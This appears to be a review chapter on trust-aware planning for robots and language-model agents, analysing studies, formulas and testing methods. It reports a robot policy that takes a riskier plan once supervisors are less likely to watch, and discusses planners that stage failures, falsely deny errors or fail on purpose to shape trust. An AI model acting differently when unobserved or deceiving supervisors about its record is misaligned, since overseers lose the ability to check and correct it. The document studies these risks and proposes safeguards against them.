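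The model has four levels of trust. An expected plan raises trust by one level. A surprising plan also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching, because they see only that the robot reached its goal. If they are watching, they may stop the robot and lose trust. When the supervisor watches with probability $\omega$, the average cost of a surprising plan is

$$(1-\omega)\,C_{\text{complete}}+\omega\,C_{\text{stopped}}$$

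Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their experiment how often people watch at each level. The costs in this table are invented: 20 for the expected plan, 5 for completing the surprising one and 50 for being stopped.

| Trust level | Chance of watching | Average cost of the surprising plan | Cost of the expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% | 37.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 64% | 33.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 52% | 28.5 | 20 |
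| 4 (highest) | 23% | 15.5 | 20 |

Under most of the settings the researchers tried, the best policy was for the robot to follow the expected plan until trust reached the top level, then switch to the surprising, lower-cost plan. Trust would drop one level whenever the supervisor caught the robot using the surprising plan, and following the expected plan once would restore it. If the supervisor had a 23% chance of watching, the robot would use the lower-cost plan on about 81% of tasks in the long run. In a simulated Mars mission starting at the lowest trust level, this policy had a total expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for always following the expected plan.

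This policy is safe only if the surprising plan really works. The researchers assume that the robot's model of the task is correct. They advise designers who doubt this to add to the model a chance of failure when nobody is watching, and a large penalty for it. Otherwise the robot will encourage the supervisor to look away when its mistakes matter most.

In a test of the policy, 79 people supervised ten rounds of a robot moving around an office. In each round, they either watched the robot or labelled images for extra points. The trust-aware robot had a significantly lower total cost than one that always followed the expected plan. The printed averages are 156 and 3,170, but the second does not fit the published test result, which implies an average of around 315. Watching added at most 30 to the total cost, so most of the gap reflects the costs the researchers assigned to the robot's routes.

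In the final round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose plans at random and 0.39 with one that always took the most efficient route. A robot that always behaved as expected built trust faster than the trust-aware one, but the difference was not significant.

The researchers excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of the robot. The effect sizes imply that 52 people remained, including only 10 of the 18 who had the always-expected robot. In the model, people who rarely watch have the most trust, so the exclusions probably removed many of the people the policy was designed for.

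The experiment tested predictable routes, not explanatory messages. The robot learned each person's trust from a questionnaire after every round, so the model is an MDP. A POMDP version, which the researchers leave to future work, could treat the person's decision whether to watch as an observation. By their estimates, one decision not to watch multiplies the odds of the highest trust level against the lowest by about 2.7. The robot would need several such decisions to be confident enough to take the more efficient route.

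### The Mastermind proposal

An earlier proposal, *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2023), uses the frozen-lake robot's planning method in a robot that helps people play Mastermind, a game of finding a secret four-colour code. At each turn, the robot decides whether to suggest a guess, whether to explain it and which kind of explanation to give. The hidden state contains the player's trust and their ability to solve the puzzle alone.

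The proposed reward is

$$R=\alpha\,\Delta I-\beta\,\Phi(a)$$

where $\Delta I$ is the extra progress the player makes with the robot's help, $\Phi(a)$ is the mental effort of evaluating the robot's action, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A suggestion that a skilled player would have found anyway earns nothing and still loses points for effort. The same suggestion may be worth explaining to a weaker player who would otherwise reject it. Trust brings no reward of its own.

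Preliminary data came from 36 people, who each played one round alone, one with suggestions and one with explained suggestions. When the explanations showed which features mattered, both stronger and weaker players rejected fewer good suggestions, but only the stronger players also accepted fewer bad ones. With three types of explanation and two levels of skill, each group contained about six people, which is too few to set a policy. The researchers planned to train the robot on more data and test it on new players, but they do not appear to have published any results from that second stage. Their frozen-lake study uses the same planning method but leaves the player's ability out of the hidden state.

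### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can act, ask and explain in ordinary text, but published agents seldom use a model of the user's trust to choose among the three. For example, the agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) rates how underspecified a request is, and this rating does not depend on how much the user trusts the agent.

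*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a more general framework, in which an agent updates a belief about the user's situation and weighs the benefit of acting against the costs of interruptions, questions, errors and lost privacy. Trust and acceptance serve as evidence to interpret, and the framework warns against automatically maximising them. The agent also has to stay within a budget for each kind of cost and may take only actions that satisfy

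$$\Pr_{s\sim b}\big(\text{loss}(s,a)>H\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the largest acceptable loss and $\epsilon$ is the greatest tolerable chance of exceeding it. If an attempt has a 2% chance of causing a loss above $H$ and the designer tolerates only 1%, the agent must choose another action, such as asking, however much the user trusts it. An explanation that only raised trust would not make the attempt permissible. The framework also separates the agent's belief from its permissions, so signs that a user would probably agree do not count as consent.

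*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces a test environment called Proactivity-Gym. After an agent interacts with a simulated user, an evaluator reads the record and scores how much a user would trust the agent. The criteria include whether the user could predict the agent's behaviour and would have faith in it on untried tasks. The score does not guide the agent's choice between asking and explaining. The COMPASS system of Vázquez and colleagues does use a POMDP to guide its explanations, but that POMDP does not track trust.

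Srinivasan and Thomason's work comes closest to a trust-aware language-model assistant. They found that adapting explanations to users' reported trust reduced inappropriate reliance, first in experiments with simulated advice and then with a real language model. Their assistant always gave advice and never asked the user for help, so their work does not cover the full choice between acting, asking and explaining.

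Their data also suggest why it is hard to infer trust instead of using the trust reports. When doctors initially disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they ultimately rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. If an assistant puts the chance of low trust at 20%, one such rejection raises it only to 30%. For the shelf robot, a takeover on a hard item multiplies the odds of low trust by more than nine. The assistant's evidence is much weaker, so it would often still be unsure of the user's trust when it had to choose.

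## Testing the system and recognising how it fails

A trust-aware system can fail by misjudging the person or its own abilities, or by performing no better than a much simpler rule. A builder can find some of these faults with arithmetic alone, so it makes sense to look for them before recruiting participants.

### Checking the robot's own success rate

The shelf robot's choice on a hard item depends on the scores, the chance $\rho$ that the supervisor relies on it, and the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds. An allowed attempt is worth $3p-4(1-p)=7p-4$ points on average, and asking for help is worth 1. If only the present item matters, the robot should attempt it when

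$$\rho\,(7p-4)>1$$

Mangalindan and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at 0.94 for trusting supervisors and 0.43 for wary ones. With these values, the robot should attempt the task rather than ask for help if $p$ is above 0.72 with a trusting supervisor, or above 0.90 with a wary one. Trust therefore affects the choice only when $p$ is between 0.72 and 0.90.

| Success rate on hard items | Average score for an allowed attempt | Robot asks when its belief that trust is high is |
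|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | At any level |
| 0.73 | 1.11 | Below 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | Below 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | Below 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 1.95 | Below 0.16 |
| 0.92 | 2.44 | Never asks |

Raising the robot's success rate from 0.75 to 0.80 lowers the threshold from 0.73 to 0.38, while moving the reliance of wary supervisors up or down by one standard error shifts it only to 0.61 or 0.79. An error in estimating the robot's competence can therefore shift the threshold more than an error in estimating trust.

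The researchers set the success rate in their experiment, but a builder has to measure it. If the arm succeeds in 75 of 100 test attempts, the rough 95% interval is 67% to 83%. At a success rate of 67% the robot should always ask, while at 83% the threshold is about 0.24. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 1,800 attempts. If the interval still includes 72%, testing the arm further is probably a better use of time than collecting more data on trust.

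Overestimating the success rate can lead the system to attempt a task when asking would be better. With a trusting supervisor, each attempt is worth 0.175 points more than asking at a true rate of 75%, but about 0.48 points less at 65%, so the loss is nearly three times the gain.

The measured success rate can also depend on how closely people are watching. Suppose the arm would succeed on 65% of hard items, and attentive supervisors stop half of the attempts that are about to fail. The recorded success rate among the attempts they allow is then 79%. If the policy makes these supervisors more trusting and they stop checking, the recorded rate falls to 65%. A success rate that drops as takeovers become rarer is a sign that supervisors had been keeping failures out of the records by stopping attempts that would have failed.

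### Choosing what to compare it with

The trust-aware shelf robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that attempted everything. Testing it against several other robots would help show where such a gain comes from.

| Comparison robot | What follows if the trust-aware robot does no better |
|---|---|
| Attempts everything, the published trust-agnostic policy | Asking for help brings no gain |
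| Asks for help with every hard item | Choosing when to attempt brings no gain |
| Asks when its own chance of success is below a fixed cut-off | Knowing about the task is enough |
| Tracks trust but considers only the present item | Planning ahead brings no gain |
| Makes the same number of requests at random times | The timing of requests brings no gain |

The confidence cut-off needs particular attention in testing because the shelf task could not show whether it helps. Every hard item had the same 75% success rate, so a cut-off could only make the robot attempt all of them or ask about all of them. At the average reliance of 81.5%, the best cut-off is about 74.7%, which is so close to 75% that the two policies are almost tied.

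Real tasks vary more. Suppose half of the hard items have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 90% chance, and people rely on the robot equally often for both. The average reliance implies that about three-quarters of supervisors are trusting. If the robot considered only the current item, it would score as follows.

| What the robot can tell | Average score per hard item |
|---|---|
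| Neither the item's difficulty nor the supervisor's trust | 1.02 |
| The supervisor's trust | 1.13 |
| The item's difficulty | 1.44 |
| Both | 1.44 |

In this example, once the robot can tell the harder items from the easier ones, knowing exactly how much the supervisor trusts it adds less than a hundredth of a point. So a builder should improve the robot's estimate of its own success before adding a trust model, and then check whether the trust model still helps.

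For a system that gives advice, the comparison should also include a person working without it. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that correct advice can make the result worse. In their smallest example, a user can go left for a certain 0.5 points, or go right and face a second choice between winning 1 point and losing 1. Alone, the user goes left. The best plan is to go right and then choose the winning move, so a naive assistant recommends that. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, which at the second choice means picking at random, the average score is

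$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2$$

This beats 0.5 only when $\alpha$ is above one half. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the user averages 0.44 because the assistant sometimes persuades them to take the risky branch and then fails to get them through it. An assistant that knew the acceptance rate would recommend going left. Dieckow and Murena also compare their method with such an "oracle", which shows how much a better estimate of the user could still improve the results.

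Simulating the planned experiment can show whether it is likely to detect the effect. The shelf model predicts a gain of about 1 point per session, but luck alone makes session scores vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The experiment would need two to three thousand people, each working with both robots, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. If a study of 20 people finds a large gain, the builder should look for something the model has left out before attributing the gain to the policy.

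The main measure should be the task score, because higher trust ratings alone are weak evidence that a policy works. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which used simulated people, the scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance, and the most productive scenario had the lowest trust.

### Checking whether behaviour reveals trust

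How accurately a system can estimate a user's trust depends on the behaviour it bases the estimate on. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested four possible indicators of trust on 105 people working with the faulty reconnaissance robot. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability after each of three missions.

People who followed the robot's first recommendation in the second mission had reported significantly higher trust just before it (p = 0.0002), and the same was true of the third mission (p = 0.0011). How often people followed the robot during a mission was a less useful measure of trust, which correlated more strongly with the number of correct decisions.

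| Correlation with trust rated after the mission | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Mission 2 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Mission 3 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

By the third mission, compliance accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust ratings and correct decisions for about 29%.

The fourth indicator was how people responded around one of the robot's mistakes. Those who ignored the wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one reported the highest trust. A model that counts every refusal as distrust would lower its estimate of these people's trust. Suppose the model assumes that trusting people refuse 10% of recommendations and wary people refuse 50%. One refusal then lowers a 50% belief in high trust to 17%. If the robot later learns that its advice was wrong, and trusting people refuse wrong advice 60% of the time and wary people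 40%, the same refusal should instead raise the belief from 50% to 60%. These figures are invented, but a system can easily make this correction whenever it finds out afterwards whether its advice was right.

Only the first of these indicators compares a trust rating with a later action. For the other three, people gave the rating after the decisions, so they may have trusted the robot more because the mission had gone well. The type of explanation could also account for some of the correlation between trust and correct decisions, because better explanations had raised both with this robot.

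Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) looked at this more closely in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, using two experiments in which the robot followed a fixed script, so differences in results came from people's own choices. After accounting for the type of robot and how often people followed it, each additional correct decision went with a rise of 0.10 to 0.13 points in ratings of the robot's benevolence, on a scale of 1 to 7. The link with ratings of its ability and integrity was less consistent. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who felt good about their results gave the robot some of the credit. The data also fit the explanation of Wang and colleagues, who had interpreted the link between correct decisions and trust as a sign that trust depends on understanding when the robot is right.

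A policy that improves people's scores will probably improve their ratings too, even if it does nothing else to earn trust. Asking for a rating after the robot announces its choice but before the outcome appears would reduce this problem. Webb and Hunt add that people may understand the words in a trust questionnaire differently, which clear definitions and a briefing beforehand can partly correct.

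The belief also has to predict what people will do next better than a simpler predictor does. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, a person with high trust who drives the robot by hand moves to low trust with an estimated probability of 0.86. A hidden state that changes so readily after a manual delivery may contain little beyond the person's last choice. If each new person's recent record of relying on the robot or taking over predicts their next choice as well as the belief does, the trust model adds nothing useful for choosing actions.

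### Testing on different people and over time

Most published models pool everyone's data and give each new user the same starting belief and trust dynamics, which can hide large differences between users. Mangalindan and Srivastava report in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* that their policy did better than the baseline for most participants, which means it did not for some. An average gain can hide a group for whom the policy works badly, so a builder should look at each person's results as well as the mean.

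Starting beliefs may not carry over from one task to another. The shelf study estimated an 82% chance that a supervisor starts with high trust, while the delivery study, from some of the same researchers, estimated 6%. The researchers suggest that the delivery study participants' age and the failures they saw during practice may explain the low figure.

A robot recovers faster from a starting belief that is too high than from one that is too low. A shelf robot that starts at 0.82 with a wary supervisor will probably attempt a hard item and be interrupted, and with the full belief update, one takeover lowers its belief to about 0.30. A robot that starts at 0.06 with a trusting supervisor asks for help and learns nothing from the response. It needs nine requests on hard items before the assumed repair rate raises its belief above 0.73.

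If a robot asks one person for help many times in a row without attempting the task itself, it may have stopped learning. Scheduling an occasional attempt when failure would do little harm lets it check.

A questionnaire beforehand may not help much with setting the starting belief. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, compared a standard survey of people's general disposition to trust with their first response to a robot. The first response helped to predict later compliance in all three of their datasets. The survey did not help in two of them, and in the other, a score one point higher went with about 5% less compliance. In that same dataset, people who followed the first recommendation went on to comply almost 12% more often than those who did not. Models in the second dataset fitted poorly,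 so the first response is useful, but the system still needs to keep observing the user.

Most systems will not have enough data to fit a separate trust model for each person. As a compromise, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used ratings from 51 people to fit a model in which trust can respond differently to good and bad performance, then grouped people whose trust behaved similarly. A new user gets the parameters of the closest group. The builder still has to test whether a few early observations are enough to choose the right group.

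Users' behaviour can also drift while the system is in use. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, the assistant's results suffered most when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. When acceptance fell over time, an assistant that could stay silent saved its suggestions for the situations where they mattered most. A system tuned on enthusiastic early users is likely to overestimate acceptance, so the builder should compare predicted and actual acceptance every few weeks. Dieckow and Murena have so far tested their method only on simulated users.

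It is also possible to work out in advance how much drift a policy can tolerate. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, take a finished policy and an acceptable loss in value, and find the largest error in the observation probabilities, $\delta$, that is sure to keep the loss within that limit:

$$\max\ \delta\quad\text{such that}\quad V(Z_0)-V(Z)\le\Delta\ \text{ for every } Z \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } Z_0$$

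$Z_0$ is the designer's observation model, $Z$ is a possible true model, and $\Delta$ is the acceptable loss. Increasing $\delta$ never improves the worst case, so a binary search can find the limit on $\delta$.

The amount of error a policy can tolerate varies greatly between problems. In a standard puzzle where a listener has to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, an error of 0.003 is enough to reduce the value by 5%. In a small rock-sampling task, the error can reach 0.14 before the same share is lost. In another example, two policies for inspecting factory parts initially let through about the same share of faulty ones, roughly 1 in 100, but the policy designed for a 90% accurate machine tolerated a much greater loss of accuracy than the one designed for a 99% accurate machine. Two trust-aware policies with equal scores in the laboratory could likewise differ in how well they tolerate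 changes in people's behaviour.

Kraske and colleagues distinguish errors that stay the same, as when a supervisor is always quicker to intervene than the model expects, from errors that depend on what has happened so far, as when a supervisor becomes impatient after several requests. The second kind can cause larger losses, though the difference was slight in their small rover example. For a 10% loss, the tolerable error was 0.108 when it had to stay the same and 0.101 when it could vary.

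In the shelf model, the observation probabilities are the supervisor's reliance rates. If trusting supervisors' reliance on hard items fell from 0.94 to below 0.80, an attempt would be worth less than asking, even if the robot were certain that trust was high. To apply the full method, a builder would have to vary the reward along with the observations, because a takeover affects the robot's score as well as its belief.

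### Deciding which influence to allow

A policy can pass all of these checks and still work by misleading people. A reward maximiser will choose staged failures like the table-clearing robot's, or a false denial after a failed delivery, if either increases its reward.

A system could not follow a rule against influencing trust, because every success, failure and request may change it. There is also a good case for deliberately correcting trust that is too low or too high. Wary supervisors often interrupt the shelf robot's attempts when they should allow them, so showing them its record would help both them and the team. When supervisors trust the robot too much, the system should try to lower their trust. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that systems should promote trust that matches the robot's skills, because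 misplaced trust creates safety risks and ethical problems.

This argument justifies giving people accurate evidence, but not deceiving them, even when deception would move their trust in the right direction. People use what they see to judge when the robot needs watching, and false evidence makes those judgements worse in situations the designer did not foresee. The robot's estimate of how much trust it deserves may also be wrong. If it estimates its success rate at 80% and the true rate is 65%, accurate evidence lets the supervisor discover the mistake, which a false excuse would hide.

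The staged failure is the hardest case, because it can give someone more accurate expectations about the wine glass and prevent real damage. Fire drills are staged too, but people know that their employer holds them and have usually accepted them in advance. A robot's staged failures could be defended in the same way if its supervisors had agreed to occasional tests of their attention, although the tests might then have less effect on trust.

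A builder can test any policy that influences trust by telling one group of supervisors how the policy works, including when it changes its behaviour in response to their trust, and comparing them with a group that has not been told. If the policy's benefit disappears in the informed group, it probably depended on people not knowing. The test would also detect selective honesty, such as a robot reporting all of its successes but few of its failures.

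A designer can discourage deception by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each deceptive act. The penalty works only if

$$\lambda>\Delta p\times W$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much more likely the deception makes it that trust stays high, and $W$ is what high trust is worth over the rest of the task. In the delivery study, denial was five percentage points more likely than a short explanation to keep trust high. In the shelf task, high trust is worth at most 3.5 points over 20 hard items. Combining the two for illustration, a penalty of 0.18 points would be enough. A longer task or more valuable objects would raise $W$, and the same penalty might then fail without anyone noticing.

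Removing the deceptive action is safer, because the solver then can't choose it, whatever the reward. The builder should still run the solver in simulation with the action available. If the solver chooses it often, the model contains an incentive to deceive, and removing the action may lead to a subtler form of deception, such as choosing a careless grip in order to fail more often.

Sometimes the system can avoid the problem by needing less trust. Webb and Hunt suggest agreeing before a mission which tasks the robot may do alone, which need supervision, and what will trigger a change. If a robot searching a building finds a civilian who needs help, for example, it should ideally pass the decision to a person instead of trying to persuade the team to trust its judgement.

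### Putting limits on trust into formulas

A designer may also want to state requirements about trust directly, such as "trust must never become very low". Yu, Dong and colleagues do this in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* for an automated car that must visit junctions G, J and L in order. They write the requirements in a version of temporal logic, a formal language for specifying the order and timing of events. The requirements can cover the system's belief about trust as well as the car's position, and the solver looks for the policy most likely to meet all of them.

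In their example, the driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, should never be below 2, and on arrival at L there should be at least a 50% chance that it is 6 or 7. They write this as

$$\neg\text{Low}\ \ \mathcal U\ \ \Diamond\big(G\wedge\Diamond(J\wedge\Diamond(L\wedge\text{High}))\big)$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", $\Diamond$ means "at some point from now on", and $\mathcal U$ means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true.

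As printed, the formula does not enforce the first requirement. Under the usual meaning of these symbols, the right side is already true at the start of any trip on which the car will eventually complete the route, so the left side never has to hold. The definition of "Low" has a problem of its own, because it is true only if the probability of the lowest trust level is greater than 1. A version that does enforce the limit is

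$$\neg\text{Low}\ \mathcal U\,\Big(G\wedge\big(\neg\text{Low}\ \mathcal U\,(J\wedge(\neg\text{Low}\ \mathcal U\,(L\wedge\text{High})))\big)\Big)$$

with "Low" redefined as, say, a probability above 10% that trust is at its lowest level. Mistakes like these are easy to make and hard to see in the results. A simple safeguard is to give the checker a made-up trip on which trust collapses halfway and recovers by the end. If the trip passes, the limit is not working.

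Yu and colleagues tested two such specifications with 21 people in a driving simulator. The trust-aware routes met the first for 18 people and the second for 17, close to the computed probabilities of 84% and 73%. Across both specifications, they report a success rate of 85% for the trust-aware routes and 77.5% for the shortest routes, a difference of three drives out of about 40 of each kind. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest routes.

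A limit on trust can have bad side effects even when it works. A lower limit can make the solver more likely to choose a policy in which the system falsely denies an error, and an upper limit can make it more likely to choose one in which the system fails on purpose. The formula restricts only the level of trust, not how the system reaches it, so the designer has to restrict the actions separately.

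The system can also satisfy a limit on its belief without changing the person's trust. Suppose the shelf robot must end its session with a belief of at least 0.50 that trust is high, and the belief has fallen to 0.10. Under the model's assumptions, five requests for help on hard items would raise it above 0.50, even though the supervisor's responses to them provide no evidence about trust. A designer can prevent this by requiring some of the evidence to come from attempts that the supervisor was free to stop.
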